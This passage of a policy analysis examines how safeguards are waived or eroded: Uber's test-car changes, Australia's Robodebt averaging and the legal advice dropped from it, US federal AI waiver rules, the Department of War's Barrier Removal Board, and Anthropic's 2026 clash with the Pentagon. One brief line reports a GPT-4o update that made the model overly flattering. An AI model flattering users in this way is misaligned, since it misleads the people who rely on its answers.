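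Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune, but no manager who had changed the safeguards appears to have faced charges. This may be partly because the evidence differed. A camera showed second by second where Vasquez looked, whereas the NTSB's report does not record who approved each change or what advice they had received. If a company records who approves each change to a safeguard and why, it is easier to hold the right people responsible, which may also make them more careful.

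### What regulators required

Uber needed no regulator's approval for any of these changes. Arizona had no special safety requirements for test cars with an operator inside. No federal standard required cars to have automatic braking, so Uber broke none by switching off Volvo's system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them.

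Other states asked for more by late 2019, when the NTSB finished its report. California required a permit for testing and a yearly count of how often the driving system disengaged. Critics warned that developers might reduce the count by keeping the system engaged in riskier situations. Pennsylvania came closest to reviewing the change Uber had made in Tempe. A developer that wanted to test with one operator on roads with limits above 25 mph had to show the state a plan for enhanced training. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing there had obtained one. Federal and state rules may have changed since.

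The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crash risks and operator inattention, and that a group of experts review it before testing began. It also urged NHTSA to make the self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them continually. For changes to safeguards, continual evaluation matters most. An accurate plan submitted by Uber in the summer of 2017 would have described two operators in each car and been out of date by November.

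## Australia's Robodebt: legal advice and human checks dropped from a government plan

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software compared tax records with benefit records and calculated debts by fixed rules, without machine learning. It is relevant to AI deployment because a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reconstructed how officials changed the plan from one draft to the next. The investigators of the Uber crash gave no such account of who approved what.

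The commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview of its report. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that the plan's method might not comply with the law. In March 2015, a cabinet committee approved a version of the plan that did not mention the problem.

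### How averaging created debts

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight, so that they get help when they need it. The tax office's data came from employers, who reported a total for a longer period, often the whole tax year. The software divided this total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the software could treat the difference as undeclared earnings.

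A hypothetical woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. She then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and claims nothing. She earns A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 over the 26 fortnights. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight out of work | Actual | According to the software |
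|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates a debt of A$5,850 (13 × 450), although she reported everything correctly. A 10% penalty, which the government called a "recovery fee", brings it to A$6,435. The software also underestimates her income in the other half of the year, but she received no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

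Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Human Services had used it in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their real income. The new scheme applied it automatically when a person did not supply other evidence the department accepted.

### From the first proposal to cabinet

The Coalition government elected in 2013 made budget control and debt reduction priorities. In July 2014, Kevin Andrews, then the minister for social services, proposed a committee to develop a strategy for recovering debts owed to the government, partly through data matching. Staff at Human Services devised the new scheme in this context and called it the "PAYG Clean Up", after the pay-as-you-go tax data it used.

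| Date | Document | Averaging | Need for new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Legal and policy advice within Social Services | May produce wrong debts | Method may conflict with existing law |
| 16 January 2015 | Human Services brief to its minister, Marise Payne | Part of the plan | Possible |
| 12 February 2015 | Executive Minute, a formal briefing for ministers' approval | Part of the plan | Social Services advises that it is needed |
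| 3 March 2015 | Draft proposal for cabinet | Not mentioned | "Not required" |

LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that the royal commission found no evidence that Social Services gave Human Services the 2014 legal advice at the time. However, Social Services did raise the need for legislation with Human Services in January and February 2015. The warning also reached the ministers in the Executive Minute, which *Justice for Robodebt* quotes as saying that "legislative change would also be needed".

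Scott Morrison, who had succeeded Andrews, signed the minute on 20 February. He agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal along with the necessary changes to policy and law. Eleven days later, a new draft omitted the warning and falsely stated that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. On 25 March, the Expenditure Review Committee, which decides on budget measures for the cabinet, approved the package containing the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the package was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

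The description of the plan had changed much more than the plan itself. Both versions provided for 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings fell only from about A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Without averaging, officials would have needed other evidence of people's fortnightly pay, and the savings should have fallen considerably. The royal commission therefore did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer used averaging or needed legislation. A reviewer with both drafts could have made the same comparison at the time.

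### Officers' checks and the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, Human Services reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer examined each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay details. The department raised a debt only after this work.

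The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies across three tax years. That was about 289,000 for each year, more than 14 times the number that officers had reviewed. Human Services could achieve the promised savings only by keeping its staff out of most cases. The software could now raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed.

Recipients had to disprove these debts, some of which went back about five years. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had closed. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. Many recipients could truthfully confirm that the annual total was right, but nobody warned them that the software would average it if they did.

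The plan now depended heavily on the response of the person who received the letter, much as Uber's test car had depended on its lone operator. Only about 40% of people made contact during pilots in 2015, so Human Services had evidence that this safeguard was weak. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the system.

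### How the legal problem stayed hidden

By then, journalists had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began an inquiry into the scheme, including whether it was legal.

Social Services first gave the Ombudsman a new opinion from one of its lawyers that Human Services could use averaging "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or court decision. The department withheld the 2014 advice until the Ombudsman pressed for earlier documents. Senior officials then told him that Human Services had resolved the old concern by letting people correct the tax data, but the plan had always included that opportunity.

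The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited the report against critics for more than two years. The omission that had misled the cabinet committee also misled the Ombudsman, an outside reviewer, whose approval then made the scheme harder to challenge.

Other specialists repeatedly reached the lawyers' original view. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept using the method. Few outsiders noticed, because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible. The department did not have the opinion finalised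 or act on it.

Two Federal Court cases forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. In the first, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September 2019, he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over the relevant period.

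The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that the averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, just before the settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged data alone.

### Refunds and two settlements

In May 2020, the government promised to refund or cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and the cancelled debts came to A$1.751 billion in total. It also settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, group members received about A$112 million in 2022. (Services Australia is the successor to Human Services.)

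The law firm Gordon Legal appealed against that settlement in September 2024. A year later, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts the whole deal at A$548.5 million, including up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

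### Who answered for the decisions

The royal commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. According to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, relevant parts went to the Public Service Commissioner, the National Anti-Corruption Commissioner, the federal police and the president of a law society. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. After complaints, its inspector found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy commissioner began a new investigation in April 2025. The two inquiries reached different conclusions about several of the six.

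| Person and post | Royal commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Helped word the cabinet proposal although he knew about averaging and the legal advice | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary (top official) of Human Services | Knew that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent | No corrupt conduct |
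| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Failed in his duty to ensure that cabinet had the relevant information | No corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary of Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel of Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |

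Morrison told the royal commission that Social Services' advice on legislation had changed "by the time of the submission going to cabinet", the Namoi Valley Independent reported. In March 2026, Morrison wrote in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the anti-corruption commission had cleared him of misleading cabinet and had vindicated his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice.

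The royal commission considered whether Campbell might have missed the problem, which it said would have been "an extraordinary oversight" for someone so senior, Region reports. The commission concluded that she knew that Morrison wanted the proposal and that the savings depended on averaging. Campbell later told the anti-corruption commission that she did not recall her deputy, Malisa Golightly, telling her that Social Services had dropped its call for legislation.

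Two ministers who had been responsible for the scheme also responded to the 2023 report. RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* quotes Stuart Robert as saying he had "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme. Alan Tudge, who was in charge of Human Services during the full launch, said his lawyers saw no basis for a successful civil or criminal case against him.

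The anti-corruption commission decided on the balance of probabilities whether each person's conduct was corrupt. That is a narrower question than whether a minister or secretary did the job well, so its findings do not cover every criticism in the 2023 report. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use key admissions from the investigation and the remaining evidence was too weak.

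A separate inquiry found in September 2024 that Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, had breached the Public Service Act 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. She had raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with her chief counsel in 2018.

### Overruling advice and not seeing it

The proposal put to the Expenditure Review Committee did not mention the lawyers' advice, so the committee never decided to overrule it. Ministers may reject their specialists' advice on policy. If the committee had known of the lawyers' concern, it could have asked Parliament to change the law, given up averaging and much of the savings, or sought a second opinion. It could also have gone ahead and accepted the legal risk, although only Parliament could have removed the conflict with the statute. Someone would have been answerable for any of these choices, and a formal waiver would also have left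 a written record.

Morrison's position was different, since he had received the warning in February and presented the March proposal himself. The finding against Withnell makes Morrison's account more plausible, because it means Human Services had misled officials in Morrison's own department, Social Services. If they withdrew their objection because of a false description of the plan, a minister could honestly have believed that the problem was solved. But when a legal warning disappears within two weeks, a minister should ask what changed, and in this case that question would have been hard to answer in writing.

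It is uncertain whether full disclosure would have stopped the scheme. The 2014 legal advice was cautious, and the government badly wanted the savings. But the necessary law would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and the royal commission thought Parliament and the public would certainly have opposed that to some extent. This might have persuaded the committee to drop averaging.

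The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended ways to prevent advice from being dropped between drafts. It said every new proposal should state whether it needs legislation to be lawful. Departments should attach any legal advice on that question to each version they circulate to other agencies or cabinet ministers, and state whether the government's central legal office agrees with it. If a department leaves legal advice in draft, it should record its reasons within three months.

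The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process. Under such rules, the committee would probably have seen the 2014 advice. The rules are less effective if officials describe the plan falsely to the lawyers, because the attached advice will then be about a different plan. Lawyers therefore need to see the calculation rules as well as the proposal's wording.

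### Slow progress on automated decisions

The royal commission also called for a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. It said people should have a clear way to seek a review and a plain explanation of how the system works. Departments should publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a public body should have the power to monitor and audit the systems. An audit of Robodebt's rules could have found the flaw by testing them on a single example of uneven earnings.

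The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, but the new framework is not yet in place. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that public consultation closed in January 2025 and that, as of November 2026, the government had set no date for a draft. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September that would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision automatically, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to seek review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

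That month, the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Its main example was the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much home care older people receive. According to the centre, the tool often underestimates what they need, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct its results.

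## Waivers in the US government: civilian agencies and the Department of War

US officials can waive safety requirements for AI, but the conditions differ widely. In civilian agencies, one named official may waive a practice for one system after writing down the reasons, and the agency must publish a summary. In the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, a board may waive any requirement not set by statute. The public memorandum that created the board does not require it to give reasons. The same administration adopted both arrangements within ten months.

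### High-impact AI and the seven minimum practices

The civilian rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 3 April 2025) replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept many of the earlier safeguards, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, points out in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

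The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, their access to services such as housing or credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government assets. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that count as high-impact unless an official finds otherwise, including traffic control, medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and benefit fraud detection. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision.

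M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and its safeguards do not bind the intelligence agencies. It also excludes software that follows only human-written rules. The memo would therefore not cover an American copy of Robodebt, even though such a system would do the kind of work that OMB considers high-impact.

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect its real use;
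- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor the system for failures and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public comment on it.

The impact assessment includes a technical review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The reviewer looks for gaps, and the comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs the assessment. The reviewer has no power to block the system, but the official cannot later deny knowing about problems the reviewer raised. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put all seven practices in place or safely stop using the system.

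### How a civilian waiver works

Only an agency's chief AI officer may grant a waiver, and the officer may not delegate the decision. The waiver must cover a specific application and rest on a written risk assessment of that system where it is used. OMB accepts two grounds. The first is that following the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights. For example, a system that shuts a valve during a gas leak might be more dangerous if it had to wait for a person to confirm each action. The second is that the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB defines neither "unacceptable" nor "critical", so agencies can interpret this ground broadly. Some agencies have set a stricter standard. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

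The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, including its scope, justification and evidence. The officer keeps a central list of waivers, certifies each year that every one is still valid, and reassesses a waiver if the system or its setting changes significantly. The agency publishes a summary. Agencies may withhold some sensitive AI uses from their public lists, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to publish how many of those uses have a waiver and how many requirements they waived for each.

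The weak point is that the chief AI officer, who grants waivers, must also promote AI in the agency under M-25-21. Uber's head of operations had a similar conflict. The officer must have significant expertise in AI and so is competent to judge a waiver. The officer must also act "in coordination with other relevant officials", but this does not clearly require their consent, and OMB learns of the waiver only after the officer has granted it. The published summary is an important check because it lets outsiders question the reasons for the waiver.

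### One known waiver and several easier exits

Agencies have seldom used this power. In April 2026, FedScoop examined their public lists of AI uses and found no mention of waivers in most of them. It described the Department of Energy as "one of the only agencies with a waiver in use". OMB does not appear to have published a government-wide count of waivers.

The Department of Energy's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. However, the department's list classes the tool as not high-impact, and the review is compulsory only for high-impact tools. The department may have reclassified the tool after granting the waiver, or granted a waiver it did not need.

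Many agencies had not carried out the practices, so the small number of waivers is not good news. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 that agencies reported for 2025. Over 85% of the high-impact uses in deployment lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Missing information does not prove that a safeguard was missing, but in some cases the agencies confirmed that it was. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI had not finished the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. FedScoop found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, while still working on its assessment. Both reports predate the April deadline.

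The deadline changed some agencies' behaviour. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. But the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated lists when FedScoop checked soon after the deadline.

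An agency can also avoid the practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact. If the use is on OMB's list, an "appropriate" official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision. No independent reviewer takes part, and OMB sees the documents only if it asks. A waiver requires the chief AI officer's own decision, a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a yearly certification, and it may lift only one practice. Reclassifying the use takes less work and lifts all seven, so an official who wants to avoid a burdensome test has good reason to dispute the classification first.

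Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that had counted as affecting rights or safety under the Biden rules, 175 kept the stricter status and 32 lost it, including nine that the Department of Justice uses in law enforcement. Eight other uses gained the stricter status. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. OMB's test is whether it is *a* principal basis, and a decision can have more than one. If agencies applied the narrower wording, they may have excluded systems that belong in the category.

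Differences between departments are also hard to explain. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that Health and Human Services put only two of its nearly 450 uses in the high-impact category, compared with 23% at Homeland Security and 59% at Veterans Affairs. One of the Health and Human Services uses no longer in this stricter category processes data about the parents and guardians of children whom the authorities separated from their families. FedScoop could not determine whether the department had misclassified anything. At Homeland Security, the border agency removed a mobile identity check for travellers from the category without a justification, according to a later FedScoop report.

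The federal personnel office has gone further and advised the whole government on which AI uses count as high-impact. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) warned agencies that they may be sacrificing speed and quality in hiring by not using AI. His office thinks tools that help evaluate applicants are probably not high-impact, as Alder (2026) explains in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. However, OMB's list of high-impact uses includes "pre-employment screening". The two positions are compatible only if the tool's output is not a principal basis for rejecting anyone, which depends on how recruiters use it. If a recruiter reads only the 20 applications that a tool ranks highest out of 500, the tool has in effect rejected the other 480.

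A pilot of limited scale and duration is also exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The exemption is sensible for a small trial, since an agency often needs one to learn what a system does. But OMB does not set a maximum length or number of users, so a pilot that runs for a long time or gains many users could become an unreviewed deployment.

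ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 206 AI uses that received extensions of up to a year under the previous rules. An extension also lets an agency operate without a safeguard, but unlike a reclassification, it has an end date.

### Homeland Security's power to waive its own prohibitions

In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security put a revised AI directive into effect. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. One prohibition bars the department from using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of people, or for improper predictions of their emotions or future behaviour.

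Tom Bowman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the officer can lift a prohibition without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notifying Congress or the public, and without setting an expiry date. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects a capable officer could always write a justification that meets this condition.

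The condition protects some requirements more than others. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the officer should still have to give written grounds before skipping a test of a high-impact system, and report to OMB within 30 days. The surveillance prohibition is the department's own rule, and M-25-21 sets no conditions for waiving it. On Bowman's account, the officer could therefore lift a ban on a whole kind of use with less paperwork than it takes to skip one test.

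Keeping the prohibition with a power of waiver leaves more protection than repealing it would, but people can read a repeal and object to it. If the department grants a waiver without notice, the ban stays in the published directive and misleads anyone who relies on the text. This matters in practice because ICE awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would allow it to monitor a million people. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any AI in those services against the directive. There is no public evidence that the officer has waived the prohibition.

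### The Department of War's January memorandum

In its AI strategy, a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It launched seven projects, including AI tools for all three million staff and software agents to assist with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. It called for suppliers to make it possible to deploy a new model within 30 days of its public release. The department also ordered that its contracts permit "any lawful use", a requirement that later mattered to Anthropic.

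The memorandum calls for eliminating "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding. The blockers include data sharing, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate (the security approvals a computer system needs before use). They also include "test and evaluation and certification", which is how the department finds out whether a system works and is safe enough. Officials are to approach risk "as if we were at war".

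The strategy also tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, but in AI research the word means that a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. M-25-21 requires a separate risk assessment for each system before a waiver, whereas the strategy ranks these risks in advance for all systems, whether they draft letters or help to choose targets.

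The department's incentives also favor fast deployment. Each month, the seven projects report how fast they deploy, and the department's Chief Digital and AI Office ranks many other AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to the mission. A dangerous failure might lower a system's measured contribution to the mission, but the memorandum creates no separate measure of failures.

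Hegseth, the secretary of war, was blunter in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, where he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A tester who finds a serious fault has to block progress for a while. If colleagues treat that as obstruction, the tester may report the fault less firmly or not at all, and then no one would have to seek a waiver. In the same speech, Hegseth announced that the department would offer its staff Grok, whose instructions xAI had twice failed to protect from unapproved changes in 2025.

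The 30-day target for new models is a problem whichever supplier the department uses, because a new version can behave differently from the old one in ways that the supplier's own tests miss. This happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too flattering. If the department replaces its models every few months, its test results will soon apply only to models that it no longer uses.

### What is known about the Barrier Removal Board

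The memorandum orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements and escalate blockers for immediate resolution". According to Lopez, unresolved matters go to the deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official.

The public text does not name the board's members or require that they include a tester, a lawyer or a safety specialist. It sets no criteria for granting a waiver and does not require waivers to be recorded. The memorandum has a classified annex, and the department may have written further rules, so the board's process may be more structured than the public text suggests. None of its waivers appears to have become public.

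| | M-25-21 | Homeland Security directive | Barrier Removal Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency's chief AI officer, in person | The department's chief AI officer | A board under the research and engineering under secretary |
| What they may waive | Minimum practices for one application | Anything in the directive, including prohibitions | Any requirement not set by statute |
| Grounds | Higher overall risk, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | Any that are consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy | None in the public text |
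| Record | Written reasons, report to OMB, public summary | No notice to Congress or the public, according to Bowman | None in the public text |
| Time limit | Yearly certification | None, according to Bowman | None in the public text |

The limit to "non-statutory" requirements protects the tests that Congress has written into law, but not the department's own directives, manuals and standards, which contain much of the detail on how to test a system and who must approve it.

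M-25-21 should still limit the board in some cases, because it exempts national security systems, which include most weapons and command systems, but not the whole department. For example, a diagnostic tool in an ordinary military hospital would normally count as high-impact. The chief AI officer may not delegate waiver decisions, so the board could not properly waive a minimum practice for that tool by itself. OMB excuses the department from listing its individual AI uses but not from reporting waivers.

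### Autonomous weapons

The department has an older and much narrower waiver for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve some of these weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. The same officials must agree again before the weapon enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, do not need this review.

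The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the legal review, so one check remains even in an emergency. One identifiable person makes the decision, on a stated ground.

The January memorandum does not settle whether the Barrier Removal Board can waive the directive's senior review. The board could claim that power because the directive is department policy, which makes the review a non-statutory requirement. The more natural reading is that the directive's specific rule still applies and only the deputy secretary can waive the review, since otherwise the board could skip it without any urgent need.

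The defence policy act for 2024 requires the department to notify congressional committees of changes to this directive within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive, so the approvals and the waiver described here may not last.

### Speed against testing

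The department argues for speed on the grounds that soldiers may die if an enemy adopts better software first while their own side's version awaits approval. Some of the delay is also wasteful. The memorandum aims, among other things, to have offices accept one another's security authorisations, so that a system that has passed a check in one part of the department need not repeat it in another. Civilian experience lends the case for speed some support. Technologists told Brookings that a cautious culture in federal agencies can hold back even useful projects, and that backing from senior leaders helped them expand pilots.

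Whether delay is the greater risk still depends on the system. Suppose a base faces ten drone attacks a month and its present defences stop 60% of them. A new AI system would stop 80% if it works but might stop only 30% if it has a hidden flaw, and testing it would take two months. Over those two months, the present defences would stop 12 of 20 attacks, while a working new system would stop four more and a flawed one six fewer. If the staff would need the full two months to notice a flaw, fielding the system immediately would stop more attacks on average only if the chance of a flaw is below 40% (at 40%, 4 × 0.6 = 6 × 0.4).

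The testers are best placed to estimate that chance. They might put it at 5%, where a waiver makes sense, or at 60%, where a waiver would lead to deaths. They might also suggest running the new system beside the old one for two weeks. A general instruction that slowness is worse doesn't help the board tell these cases apart.

*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a George Washington University law paper, criticizes the strategy for treating speed and oversight as a zero-sum trade. It argues that controls that used to be the baseline become exceptions for officials to negotiate. The paper is most persuasive on capacity. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have shrunk the workforce that buys and oversees the department's systems, just as the memorandum gives officials more discretion. A good waiver decision takes more skill than following a checklist, because someone has to work out what the skipped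 test would have found and what else could catch the same fault. The paper predicts that as the workforce shrinks, the gap between officials' power to grant waivers and the department's capacity for oversight will widen.

This is a prediction about risk and does not show that any particular waiver has caused harm. The board may have spent its meetings removing duplicate forms, or it may have approved systems that no one had tested properly. Congress and the public cannot tell which as long as the department publishes nothing about the board's decisions.

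The department can record its waivers while keeping the details of a weapon secret, which is fair. If it followed OMB's rule for sensitive civilian systems and published only the number of waivers, it would reveal little to an enemy. Internally, it could keep a page on each waiver that lists who approved it, the test they skipped, the reason, the tester's estimate of the risk and the date the requirement applies again. The end date matters most for software that changes every month, because a new version may make a reasonable waiver reckless.

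Such a page would not slow the board down much. The January memorandum already requires anyone in the department who refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office to justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. The under secretary could ask his own board for a similar justification when it waives a safety test.

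## The US government and Anthropic in 2026: a demand to lift limits and an order to withdraw models

The Trump administration tried twice in 2026 to change Anthropic's deployment plan for its Claude models. In February, the Department of War demanded that the company lift two limits on military use, which would have loosened the plan. In June, the Department of Commerce tightened it by ordering the company to keep its two newest models from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

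### The two limits Anthropic kept

The military was already using Claude widely. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's tasks. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It allowed foreign intelligence work and supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

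The department's January AI strategy required contracts to permit "any lawful use", so a use that Anthropic considered dangerous or wrong would be allowed unless a law prohibited it. This matters most for surveillance because, as Amodei points out, the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, on a scale that no team of analysts could manage.

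### From the deadline to the designation

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. He gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. The department threatened that, if Anthropic refused, it would drop Claude and label the company a "supply chain risk", which would allow the government to shut its products out of military systems and contracts. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the change. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

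He refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Both used social media and cited no legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) note in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

The formal decision followed on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small website's summary of the later court opinion, traces the department's reasons largely to a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Barrier Removal Board. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its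 software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei says the company has never objected to a particular operation.

On 6 March, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described the move as still under way on 11 September, after that deadline.

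### Whether the models are reliable enough

Amodei's technical argument is that today's advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Legal permission to use a weapon doesn't make it reliable. A developer has seen its model fail in many settings and may know of weaknesses that a customer would discover only in combat, where a fully autonomous weapon would have no person to catch the error.

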